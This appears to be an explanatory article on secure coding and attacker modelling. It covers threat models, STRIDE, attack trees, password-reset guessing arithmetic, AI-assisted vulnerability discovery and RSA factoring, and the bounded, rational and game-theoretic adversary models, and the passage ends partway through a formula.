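# Secure coding and the modelling of attackers

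## Why an attacker changes what correct code means

Secure coding is the practice of writing software that keeps working as intended while someone deliberately tries to break it. It matters for nearly every program on a network, since anyone who can reach the program can send it whatever they like. Programmers mostly work to a simpler standard, which is whether the program does what its users asked for. A program can meet that standard and still fail badly when someone attacks it.

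### The basic terms

Suppose a company's employees store documents on a small web service. *Functional correctness* means that the program meets its specification on the inputs the specification covers, so an employee who asks for her own payslip gets it. A *security property* is something that must stay true whatever a hostile party does, such as "only the owner can read this file". A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker break a security property. For example, the service might check that the person asking has logged in and then fetch whichever document number the request contains, without checking whose document it is. An *exploit* is a working input or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as a request from one employee that contains the number of a colleague's payslip. A *trust boundary* is a place where data or requests pass from a less trusted party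 to a more trusted one, such as the point where a request from an employee's browser reaches the company's server.

Trust boundaries are easy to blur. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through the program, with validation code to move data safely across it. In its example, a web program copies a username from an incoming request into the session record before checking that the user has logged in. This causes no harm until another part of the program reads the name from the session and treats it as verified.

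Usage of these terms varies. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen definitions, some of which cover weaknesses that an event may "accidentally trigger" as well as those an actor may exploit. That is sensible for an organisation that has to keep its systems running whatever causes a failure, but it hides the distinction between accident and attack, which matters most for secure coding.

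Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can also be difficult. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic call a vulnerability "only a potential weakness". The company's language model, Claude Mythos Preview, found flaws including a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. This flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes of memory outside the proper area, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from it.

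A program is functionally correct if it produces the specified output for every input the specification covers. A security property, however, must hold for every sequence of actions an attacker could take. Most of those actions fall outside the specification because its writers had no reason to think of them.

This makes security hard to test. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, point out that functional mistakes show up as failed tests or runtime errors, whereas a vulnerability may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. In their experiments, code counted as secure only if it passed all the functional tests and none of a set of exploit tests succeeded against it. Without the functional tests, code that does nothing could count as secure. Even with them, code that meets both conditions may still be insecure,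 because the exploit tests cover only attacks that somebody already knew about.

### Accidental failure and chosen failure

Software often fails by accident, such as when a disk fills up, a cable comes loose or a user types a date in the wrong order. Engineers cope with such faults by keeping spares, retrying and testing on typical inputs. These methods work because accidents happen regardless of how much harm they do. That no longer holds with an attacker, who looks for the most damaging failure and causes it on purpose.

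The best-known account of the difference is Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), which discusses cryptographic protocols. These are short exchanges of messages by which computers verify each other's identity and agree on secret keys. People often got these protocols wrong, even though a protocol may have only two to five messages. One by Denning and Sacco had a disastrous flaw that nobody noticed for twelve years. Another, which Needham published with Michael Schroeder in 1978, had one that went unnoticed for seventeen years.

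The flaw in Needham's protocol shows that an attacker may need only to relay messages. Alice opens a conversation with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie passes her opening message on to Bob as if it were meant for him, then carries Bob's reply back to Alice and her answer back to Bob, and Bob ends up believing that he is talking to Alice. Anderson and Needham compare this to the mathematician John Conway's trick for beating a grandmaster at postal chess, which is to play two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and relay their moves. Charlie succeeds without breaking any encryption. He sends messages in exactly the form the protocol prescribes, but in a pattern that no honest participant would have any reason to produce. Putting the participants' names in the messages fixes the flaw.

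They also describe a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to keep working at night, while the central computers were busy. The bank wrote each customer's PIN, in encrypted form, on the card's magnetic strip, so that a machine could check it without contacting the central computers. Because nothing on the card tied the PIN to the account, a thief with a card-writing machine was able to change the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. The system still worked as the bank had specified for customers with unaltered cards.

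Anderson and Needham called this programming Satan's computer. A network under an adversary's control amounts to a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The ordinary unreliable machine is Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Six years later, in his foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier extended the phrase from protocols to secure programming as a whole. He wrote that making a program work takes persistence and making it reliable in the face of random errors is much harder, and he put making it secure in a class of its own. The extension is a little loose, because Anderson and Needham assumed an opponent who could alter any message on the network, while the attacker of an ordinary program often controls only what he sends across a trust boundary. But the argument requires only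 that the attacker can choose what he sends.

### What the choice is worth

Suppose a program crashes on exactly one of the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) values of a 32-bit number. If 1,000 requests arrive every second, each with a random value, the program crashes about once every 50 days on average. A million random tests before release would have roughly one chance in 4,300 of finding the bug. The operator might never look for the cause and simply restart the program every couple of months.

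An attacker who knows of the bug can crash the program with one request, and can send another as soon as it is running again. Lengthening the number to 64 bits raises the average wait for a random crash to about 585 million years, but the attacker still needs only one request.

The attacker does have to know, though, and knowledge costs effort. One might expect a rich defender to win a race to find the bugs first. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, worked through an invented case which suggests otherwise. A large product has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing, on average, to show itself. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one of them. A defender with 10 million hours finds 10,000, which is only 1 percent of the total, so there is only a 1 percent chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, ten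 times what his own assumptions give. The corrected figures make his point stronger.)

The result depends on bugs being so numerous that two searchers rarely find the same one. Anderson allowed that perhaps only one bug in a hundred matters for security, which would make the attacker's job a hundred times harder but still far easier than the defender's. He also saw ways to overcome the attacker's advantage, such as a new compiler that removes a whole class of bugs at once, or a security-critical part small enough for people to find all its bugs.

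### The OpenBSD bug

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers are known for putting security first. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD's networking code. The bug let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. OpenBSD's developers fixed the bug before the report came out.

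TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver reports which ones have arrived. An extension that OpenBSD adopted in 1998 lets the receiver report separate ranges of bytes. If bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 have arrived, the sender needs to resend only 11 to 14. The sender keeps a list of these gaps. When a new report arrives, the sender deletes any gap that the report fills, and if the report reveals a new gap further along, the sender adds it to the end of the list.

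The code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. This was usually harmless. The machine crashed only if a single report both deleted the one gap on the list and required a new one, because it then tried to attach the new entry to a deleted entry. That could happen only if the start of the stretch was both at or before the gap and beyond the highest byte reported so far, which is impossible for ordinary numbers.

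These numbers, however, come from a 32-bit counter that returns to zero when it is full, much as a clock starts over after twelve. On a clock face, you can tell which of two nearby times comes first, but not when the times are half a dial apart. OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting one from the other, which gives the right answer as long as they are within half the counter's range of each other. In legitimate traffic they always are, but a forged report whose start lay far enough away could pass both comparisons at once.

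Accident would eventually trigger the failure in the 32-bit arithmetic above, but honest traffic would never have triggered this one, however long the machines ran. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, a news article on the system's next release, judged that the crash had probably never occurred in practice. Somebody had also already checked this code for bad values. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found that the surrounding lines were 25 to 27 years old and included an old change whose label mentions more validity testing of these same gaps.

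The FFmpeg flaw is of the same kind. Triggering it requires a video frame cut into 65,536 slices, whereas real video uses a few per frame. Years of testing with millions of random files had missed it.

The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs of the model, cost less than $20,000, and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues add that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

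The small patch that OpenBSD (2026) issued on 25 March, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, rejects any stretch that starts too early and checks that the last list entry exists before attaching anything to it. OpenBSD filed the patch as a "reliability fix", which is an odd label for a bug that no accident would set off. The label seems to reflect the effect, a crash, more than the cause, since OpenBSD files some other crashes that a malicious server can provoke under the same heading. The bug still fits the definition in NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, which covers weaknesses in code that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits them, because a crash that an attacker can trigger at will is a loss of availability.

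### Writing the program and deciding what to protect

Secure coding, in the narrow sense, is writing the program so that its security properties hold. Security engineering is the wider job of deciding what to protect, from whom and how. Anderson and Needham give an example in which the security engineering failed. Customers with prepayment electricity meters buy a token in a shop and take it home to the meter. One system protected the amount encoded in the token but not the tariff code, so people could produce tokens priced at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, which kept a meter running almost forever. The code that protected the amount may have been flawless, but nobody had asked what a customer who wanted cheap electricity would try to change.

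Mistakes of this sort are common. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banks and utility meters in which the great majority of real security failures came from blunders in design and management.

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes a product's security policy as "generally implicit", meaning that people have to infer it from the code or the programmer's assumptions. For example, a hospital may want nurses to see only the records of patients who were in their department during the past 90 days. If nobody writes that rule down, whoever codes the database query ends up setting the policy. Security engineers try to prevent this with a threat model, a statement of who might attack the system, what they want and can do, and which attacks the design should withstand.

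More and more often, an AI system writes the query, which raises two questions. The first is whether secure coding needs a model of attackers at all. The OpenBSD repair required only that the code not trust numbers from outside, regardless of who sent them or why, while the meter's designers needed some idea of what their customers wanted. If secure coding does need such a model, the second question is whether having one makes a coding AI less confined, meaning that its knowledge, aims, actions and skills are harder to keep within programming than those of an AI that only makes code work.

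## What a threat model says about the attacker

The makers of the prepayment meter could have caught their mistake with a threat model. Most methods of threat modelling are based on four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good job? In the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, Braiterman, Shostack, Marcil and colleagues put these questions at the centre of threat modelling and define the practice as analysing representations of a system. None of the questions mentions an attacker, and they list exaggerated attention to adversaries as a bad habit.

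### Starting from the system

An engineer usually answers the first question with a data-flow diagram. It has boxes for people and outside systems, circles for programs that handle data, parallel lines for stored data, arrows for moving data, and dashed lines for trust boundaries.

For example, a shop's website may let customers reset forgotten passwords by email. A customer enters her email address, and the server generates a random six-digit code, stores it and sends it to her through a mail service. She types the code into the page and chooses a new password. The diagram shows her browser, the server, the accounts database and the mail service, with a trust boundary wherever data enters the server from outside. It should also show the help desk, whose staff can reset a password over the phone. A programmer working only from the code would probably leave the help desk out.

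Many engineers answer the second question with STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999. The name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Threat | Meaning | Example in the password reset |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passing for someone else | A stranger guesses the code and gets into the customer's account |
| Tampering | Altering data or code | A user enters a valid code for his own account, then swaps in another customer's account number before choosing the new password |
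| Repudiation | Denying one's own action | The shop keeps no log, so a customer can deny having changed her password |
| Information disclosure | Learning what should stay private | The page answers "no such account", which reveals who is a customer |
| Denial of service | Stopping the system from working | A stranger uses up the guesses and locks the customer out |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A help-desk tool meant for customers' passwords also resets administrators' passwords |

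To fill in this table, an engineer has to know where the data goes and assume that somebody may send anything across a trust boundary. She does not have to know who would do it or why, just as with the OpenBSD bug. For instance, she can fix the tampering flaw by having the server store which account the code was for, instead of relying on the browser to send it back.

Microsoft had practical reasons for starting from the system. It asked the developers of each feature to do their own threat modelling. Shostack, who helped its product teams do this, wrote in 2007 that some people were great at thinking like an attacker while others had trouble. Earlier versions of the process had as many as 11 steps, including listing the assets to protect. He expected anyone but a security expert to get stuck on that step when modelling, say, a graphics library. He also noted that some people use "threat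 model" to mean the attackers they want to stop, whereas Microsoft used it to mean the attacks.

A list of attacks is not enough to answer the third and fourth questions. STRIDE shows that a stranger might guess the code, but whether six digits are enough depends on who is guessing and what they want.

### The attacker's attributes

A fuller threat model also describes the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that it typically states the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper is about machine-learning systems, such as image classifiers, and inputs designed to fool them, but its argument for stating these things applies to any defence. Unless the designers say what the attacker can do, the defence is either impossible to prove wrong or trivial to prove wrong, since an attacker without limits could rewrite the defender's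 program. For ordinary software, it helps to divide capabilities into access and resources, and to describe the attacker's behaviour as well.

**Goal.** The fullest list of goals here comes from *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, by Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues. In 2004 they were designing the defences of LOCKSS, a system in which libraries keep copies of online journals on cheap computers that check and repair one another's copies. They distinguished five adversaries. The Stealth adversary wants to damage the contents without anyone noticing until it is too late. The Nuisance adversary sets off alarms until the staff ignore them or switch them off. The Attrition adversary wants to stop the system for long enough to hurt the organisation that depends on it. The Thief takes services or information, and the Spy watches who uses the system and for what. A defence may stop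 one of these adversaries and help another, as the password reset will show.

**Knowledge.** Designers can follow Kerckhoffs' principle, from 1883, and assume that the attacker knows everything about the design except some small secret, such as a key. This spares them from guessing what a particular attacker has found out. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues add that the defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and that an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. The reset code meets both conditions, because the server makes a new one each time and a wrong guess rules out only one value. A mother's maiden name, which many websites have used as a security question, meets neither condition very well, because the customer cannot change the true answer and relatives know it.

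A threat model specifies what access the attacker has. The attacker might be anyone on the internet, a customer with an account, a help-desk employee or somebody holding a customer's unlocked phone. Rosenthal and colleagues assumed that some participants who seem honest conspire with the attacker and pass on whatever secrets they hold.

Even researchers often leave the attacker's powers vague. *A Forensically Sound Adversary Model for Mobile Devices* (Do, Martini and Choo, 2015) compares seven published adversary models from cryptography, network security and phone security. All seven gave the adversary a goal, but only three fully defined what it could do. One of the others assumed a "strong" adversary, with little further detail.

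Rosenthal and colleagues assumed an adversary with the resources to use a million computers for 100 hours, or 100,000 computers for 100 days, and to hide behind a million IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. They based these figures on an imagined worm, a program that spreads by itself, that infected three times as many machines as the Code Red worm had. How long the attacker could keep those machines depended on how quickly their owners cleaned them up, so the estimate of the attacker's resources is partly an estimate of that. At least a third of the computers that Code Red infected were still infected a month after the attack began.

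Military planners distinguish what an enemy could do from what they expect it to attempt, and Rosenthal and colleagues borrowed the distinction. They planned mostly for what the adversary could do. They admitted that a real attacker would have to compete with other criminals for infected machines and would struggle to coordinate so many of them, but wrote each time that designers could take no comfort from this. Because they were so cautious, the adversary they planned for was too strong to defeat. They concluded that a system was unlikely to come through such an attack unimpaired, and that a more reasonable aim was to slow the failure until people could intervene.

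### Five guesses at a six-digit code

The shop's reset code has a million possible values, and the server cancels it after five wrong guesses. A thief who wants one particular customer's account and can guess at only one code has a 1 in 200,000 chance of success, a risk most shops would accept.

Now suppose the thief will settle for any account. He requests codes for a million customers and makes five guesses at each. The expected number of successes is 1,000,000 × 5/1,000,000 = 5, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000005)^1,000,000, or about 99.3 percent. Each code is as hard to guess as before, but the protection that was adequate against the first thief is useless against this one. To push his chance of getting even one account below 1 percent, the shop would need nine-digit codes. Eight digits would leave it at about 5 percent.

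Whether the second thief exists depends on what someone could do with a stranger's account, not on this arithmetic. A random account is worth stealing if it holds saved payment cards, but probably nobody will bother if it holds only a preferred text size. A cautious designer can skip the question and plan for both thieves, but then every customer has to copy out nine digits.

#### Rate limits

"Five guesses" is also incomplete, because the thief may be able to request another code. On average, he needs 200,000 codes to get into one chosen account. If he can request one every second, that takes a little over two days. If the server allows each account only one code an hour, it takes about 23 years. A limit of one a day would be safer still, but a customer whose email didn't arrive would have to wait until the next day. Choosing the limit therefore requires knowing something about how honest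 customers behave.

A limit on attempts per account does not stop a thief who tries each of a million accounts once. To stop him, the shop might limit each IP address to one account a day. With 1,000 addresses he could then try 1,000 accounts a day and would get into one about every 200 days. With the million addresses that Rosenthal and colleagues allowed for, he would expect to get into five a day. Whether this defence is adequate therefore depends on a single estimate, the number of addresses the attacker can use.

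The shop could also limit the total number of resets. If it normally handles 2,000 a day, it could suspend the feature once the count reaches 20,000. This would hinder the Thief, but one who stayed just under the limit, with 18,000 attempts a day, would still take over an account about every 11 days. Worse, an Attrition adversary, who merely wants to annoy the shop, could switch off password resets for every customer by sending enough requests.

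#### Finding the accounts

The thief needs email addresses that belong to customers. If he has a list of a million addresses and only one in twenty belongs to a customer, his attempts reach 50,000 accounts and he can expect an average of 0.25 successes. But if the reset page displays "no such account" for addresses that don't belong to customers, he can use it to find the million customers in a list of 20 million addresses and make guesses only for their accounts.

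A site can hide whether an account exists by giving the same answer, after the same delay, in either case. The sign-up page needs the same treatment, since a message that an address is "already registered" reveals the same information. A programmer can follow this rule without thinking about attackers, but somebody first had to work out why an attacker would want to know whether an account exists.

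#### The help desk

A thief who wants one particular account has a better option than guessing the code. He can phone the help desk, say that he is the customer and has lost access to his email, and ask the clerk to reset the password. If this works once in 50 calls, a call is 4,000 times as likely to succeed as guessing a single code, and adding digits to the code won't reduce the chance that a call succeeds.

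The designer cannot calculate the figure of one in 50 and has to estimate it by thinking about the caller, who may know the customer's birthday and last order, and the clerk, who may have other callers waiting and want to help. Rosenthal and colleagues found it easier to imagine an invulnerable computer than an incorruptible human. They mention a survey that purported to show that most commuters at a London station would give up their passwords for a ballpoint pen. The evidence is weak, because nobody seems to have checked whether the passwords were real, but a designer who has to estimate how a clerk will behave will rarely have much better.

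The phone is little use to a thief who wants accounts in bulk, because each call takes minutes. The shop can also remove most of the guesswork about clerks by taking the decision away from them. If the help-desk tool only lets clerks send a code to the email address on file, a caller can't persuade them with a sad story to do anything else. But customers who have lost access to their email will also lose their accounts, unless the shop finds another way to identify them. A rule can therefore replace a model of the attacker and the clerk, but someone still has to judge whether honest customers will accept it.

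### Putting a price on an attack

The most direct way to combine such estimates is an attack tree, a method Schneier popularised in a 1999 article. The attacker's goal is the root, and the ways of reaching it are branches. Some branches are alternatives, while others are steps that are all required. The analyst assigns a cost to each of the outermost branches and works back to the root, choosing the cheapest alternative and adding up the costs of required steps.

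With invented prices, a tree for taking over one chosen account at the shop might have three alternatives:

- guess codes at one an hour for some 23 years: $50,000
- break into the customer's mailbox: $500
- buy her personal details for $30 and pay a practised caller $100 to phone the help desk: $130

The attack therefore costs $130. Lengthening the code makes the first branch more expensive but doesn't change the total. Restricting the help desk to the address on file removes the last branch and raises the total to $500, after which the shop should turn to protecting mailboxes. The exercise is useful because it shows the shop which branch to spend money on. Its weakness is that the total depends entirely on the cheapest branch. An analyst who forgot about the help desk would get $500, nearly four times too much, and the forgotten branch is likely to be one that involves people, because it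 doesn't appear in the source code.

The Common Criteria, an international standard under which laboratories certify products such as smart cards, rates attacks in points instead of money. An evaluator scores an attack on the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and opportunity for access it requires. The sum gives the *attack potential*, on a scale from basic to beyond high, and the maker claims resistance up to some level. Guessing codes for any account would score near the bottom on every count, since it takes an ordinary computer, modest skill and perhaps a day. For one chosen account at one code an hour, the score for time would be the maximum, which covers everything over six months. The evaluator doesn't score the attacker's goal and considers it only when deciding what counts as success.

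OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, does include motive in its risk-rating method. The method scores a group of attackers from 0 to 9 on skill, motive, opportunity and size, and averages these with four scores for the vulnerability itself. This averaging is crude, because a large, skilled group with easy access and almost no reason to attack might score 9, 9, 9 and 1, which averages 7, even though such a group would rarely attack. Multiplying the scores would reflect this better, but they are rough enough that the choice of formula may not matter much.

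### Estimates that go out of date

Even a good estimate of an attacker's resources eventually goes out of date. RSA, a widely used method of encrypting and signing messages, is a clear recent example. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor that number can work out the private key. Choosing a key length therefore means estimating how large a number an attacker can factor.

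The public record for factoring an RSA number had stood at 829 bits since February 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. *New RSA number factored* estimates that this is about as hard as breaking a 74-bit symmetric key. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's model Claude and published the two primes on his page, *RSA-896* (2026). Lu had used Cognition's coding agent, Devin, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, although an early Scientific American article gave the impression that he had worked without AI.

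Neither record needed a new factoring method. Claude adapted existing software to run on GPUs, and *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that factoring the 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The agents mainly saved skilled labour, which anyone assessing this attack a year earlier would have counted as scarce.

Factoring a 1,024-bit number should be about 30 times as hard as factoring an 896-bit one, and take some 900 GPU-years. This is a rough estimate from the standard running-time formula for the number field sieve, the best known factoring method for ordinary computers. At around $30,000 per GPU-year, the attack would cost $27 million, or less for an organisation with idle GPUs. Ivezic reported Weis as saying that 1,024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of GPUs. Factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about a trillion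 GPU-years by the same formula, so 2,048-bit keys remain safe from this attack.

Attacking 1,024-bit keys has kept taking fewer resources. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, agents working with cryptographers found a less demanding way to factor such keys and also reduced the resources needed to forge signatures. Forgery is a different goal from recovering the key and takes a different amount of resources. Schneier (2026) described on his blog an attack that forged 1,024-bit signatures in 1,380 core-years without ever finding the private key. The attack works only on signatures without the formatting that real systems normally add, so it threatens fewer systems than factoring does.

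Governments have begun to revise their estimates too. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. NSA guidance from the same week, summarised in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), urges a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for systems that cannot move yet. On 3 December NIST (2026) called it "both prudent and urgent" to re-evaluate projections in light of AI's growing analytic ability.

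The replacements also depend on estimates. Some of the new standards rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A few days before the agencies' statement, Anthropic published theoretical results that, in its words, "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". It stressed that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems. NIST assessed the results and remains confident in its standards.

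An estimate of what attackers can do goes out of date, which matters more the longer a secret has to last. A shop's reset code can expire after ten minutes, so the shop needs to know only what attackers can do today. An encrypted medical record may have to stay private for fifty years, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can.

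## Four ways to model an adversary

A designer can avoid many of these estimates by assuming less about the attacker. The table orders adversary models by how much they assume about the attacker's mind.

| Model | What it says about the attacker | What the coder has to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Any input | Nothing | The program and the property it must keep |
| Bounded adversary | A list of powers and limits | Which messages, keys and computations are within reach |
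| Rational adversary | Goals and costs, and the sense to pick the attack that pays best | What each attack earns and costs him, and what he can observe |
| Behavioural adversary | Habits, biases and limited attention | How a real person is likely to choose, mistakes included |

### Any input

In the simplest model, a security property must hold for every input, whoever sends it. Suppose a program keeps a list of 100 prices, numbered 0 to 99, and a customer's request contains the number of the price to show. The program must never read memory outside the list. A request for price number −7 might come from a typing mistake, a broken browser or a thief, and the same check rejects it in each case. The OpenBSD repair worked this way. To write such a check, a coder has to consider the list and every number a request could contain, but not the people who might send it.

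The model still assumes that attackers act only through inputs, and that the machine behaves as its description says. *The HACMS program*, an account of a US military project on provably secure software, shows how the second assumption can fail. In 2011 John Regehr, who tests compilers by feeding them random programs, reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, including some in CompCert, which has a mathematical proof of correctness. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. Regehr found none in the middle part of the compiler, where every other compiler had bugs, after about six years of processor time. The first assumption fails when a thief works out a smart card's key by measuring how much power the card draws, which requires no unusual input.

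### A bounded adversary

Some security properties cannot hold against every conceivable attacker. For example, anyone who guesses the key can read an encrypted message. Designers therefore list the attacker's powers and limits, and require the property to hold against anything an attacker with those powers and limits could do.

#### The Dolev-Yao attacker

In 1983, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published the best-known list of an attacker's powers. Their attacker controls the network and can read, intercept and replay any message, build new messages from parts he already has, and decrypt anything he has the key to, but he cannot break the encryption itself. A designer can treat these powers as rules for adding to the set of messages the attacker knows. For instance, if the set contains an encrypted message and its key, the attacker can add the decrypted contents. A secret is safe if no sequence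 of these steps produces it, and software can search for such a sequence.

The result can depend on a single item in the list of what the attacker can do. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) recounts how researchers had analysed Needham and Schroeder's 1978 protocol against an attacker who controlled the whole network but could not take part under his own name. In 1995 Lowe allowed the attacker, Charlie, to be a participant and, without needing to know his motives, found an attack in which Charlie passes Alice's messages on to Bob.

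Halpern and Pucella also invented a protocol, "Duck-Duck-Goose", that shows a gap in the Dolev-Yao model. A computer sends its secret key over the network one bit at a time, so an attacker who knows the protocol can record the bits and learn the key. The Dolev-Yao rules contain no step for this, so an analysis based on them cannot conclude that the attacker knows the key. The rules also leave out lucky guesses.

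#### The guessing game

Cryptographers test encryption with a game that does allow for guesses. The attacker in this game is an algorithm.

1. A referee picks a secret key at random.
2. The attacker may ask for encryptions of any messages it likes.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. The referee tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result.
4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, and then guesses which message the referee chose.

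Blind guessing is right half the time. The attacker's *advantage* measures how far it departs from that:

Advantage = |2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1|

An attacker that is right 51 percent of the time has an advantage of 0.02, and one that is always right has an advantage of 1. The encryption passes if every efficient algorithm has a negligible advantage. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than the reciprocal of every such power.

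Suppose a hospital encrypts test results with a method that always turns the same message into the same code. The attacker submits "positive" and "negative" and receives the code for one of them. It then asks for an encryption of "positive" and checks whether the two codes match, which gives it an advantage of 1. The usual remedy is to mix fresh random data into each encryption. The designer need not ask who would want the test results, since the requirement covers every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet.

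People who don't describe an attacker tend to test the wrong thing. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audited 24 security claims from 12 studies of keys made from biological data and found none fully supported, often because the studies described no attacker. Several studies cited passing a randomness test as evidence of strength. Such a test shows that the output looks random, but an attacker may still be able to reproduce it.

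A proof against a bounded adversary covers only the attacks that the model includes. DFC, a candidate in the US competition for a new standard cipher in the late 1990s, came with a proof of security against certain attacks. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, other researchers then applied attacks from outside the proof's model to reduced versions of the cipher. DFC's designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability".

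Bounded adversaries often have goals, but these goals define what counts as success without explaining why anyone would want it. *Adversary-Augmented Simulation to evaluate fairness on HyperLedger Fabric* (Mahe, Abdallah and colleagues, 2024) simulates attacks on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. The attacker's goal is to reach any state in which a specified property is false, and it has a budget for actions such as infecting computers.

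### A rational adversary

A rational adversary attacks only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. If a successful attack earns b, an attempt costs c and the defence stops a share p of attempts, then attacking is worthwhile when b(1 − p) > c. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses this condition in its simulations. An attack that costs $100 and would earn $500 stops being worthwhile once the defence blocks 80 percent of attempts. A defence that lets some attacks through can therefore be good enough, a conclusion that someone who plans for every possible input would never reach.

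#### Two targets and one guard

Suppose the shop from the password example has one analyst, who can watch one of two servers each night. Target 1 holds gift-card codes. A thief could sell them for 10 (in thousands of dollars), but the shop can cancel most of them and would lose only 4. Target 2 holds order records, which are worth 4 to the thief but would cost the shop 10. If the thief attacks the server the analyst is watching, he gains nothing and the shop loses nothing.

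This is a *Stackelberg security game*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The defender commits to a plan and the attacker responds to it. Over many nights the thief can learn how often the analyst watches each server, but not which one she will watch tonight. If she watches target 1 with probability p, the expected results are:

| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
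| Shop's loss | 4(1 − p) | 10p |
| Thief's gain | 10(1 − p) | 4p |

If the shop does not know what the thief values, it can minimize the larger of its two possible losses. Raising p lowers the loss at target 1 and raises the loss at target 2, so the larger loss is smallest when the two are equal. Setting 4(1 − p) = 10p gives p = 2/7. The shop then expects to lose 20/7, or about 2.86, whichever server the thief attacks.

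If the shop knows the thief's values, it can predict his choice. He prefers target 1 when 10(1 − p) > 4p, or p < 5/7. Within that range the shop loses 4(1 − p), so it should raise p. Above 5/7 the thief switches to target 2 and the loss jumps to more than 7. The best plan is p = 5/7, where the thief is indifferent between the targets and the shop loses 8/7, or about 1.14, if he attacks target 1. A careful shop would choose p = 0.7 instead of relying on him to do so. The thief then expects 3 from target 1 and 2.8 from target 2, and the shop loses 1.2.

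Knowing what the thief wants cuts the expected loss by more than half. The loss is lower because the shop leaves the order records unwatched on most nights, which is safe only because this thief cares little about them. A saboteur who wanted to hurt the shop would attack the records, and the expected loss under the plan with p = 0.7 would be 7. If q is the probability that the attacker is a saboteur, the expected loss is 1.2(1 − q) + 7q, which is below 20/7 only when q is below 2/7. So acting on knowledge of the thief's aims helps only if the shop is more than about 71 percent sure that it faces the thief.

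#### Several possible attackers

A defender who cannot assign probabilities to the possible attackers can list them and prepare for the worst one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) does this with a list that includes a profit-maximiser, a state that hardly cares about cost and an attacker who only wants to disrupt. If the shop's list contains the thief and the saboteur, this method gives p = 2/7 again.

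Stronger defences also change who attacks. In the model from *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), making known routes less profitable drives away attackers who can no longer make enough money from them. But it also gives capable attackers more to gain from finding a new route, because the old ones now yield so little.

A computer program can stand in for a rational adversary. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) wrote the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities as an optimisation problem and had a computer solve it, to find inputs that fool a malware detector before a real attacker does. In practice, the resources an attack requires also matter. In 2006 spammers began putting their text into images to get past filters that read only words, and filter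 designers responded by analysing the images. Image spam later declined. Biggio and colleagues say the new filters may have contributed, as may the extra time and bandwidth that images required.

### A behavioural adversary

People do not calculate expected gains to the second decimal place. *Quantal response*, a model from behavioural economics, assumes that they usually choose the better option but often err when two options are close. If the thief expects U₁ from target 1 and U₂ from target 2, then

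Pr(target 1) = e^(λU₁) / (e^(λU₁) + e^(λU₂))

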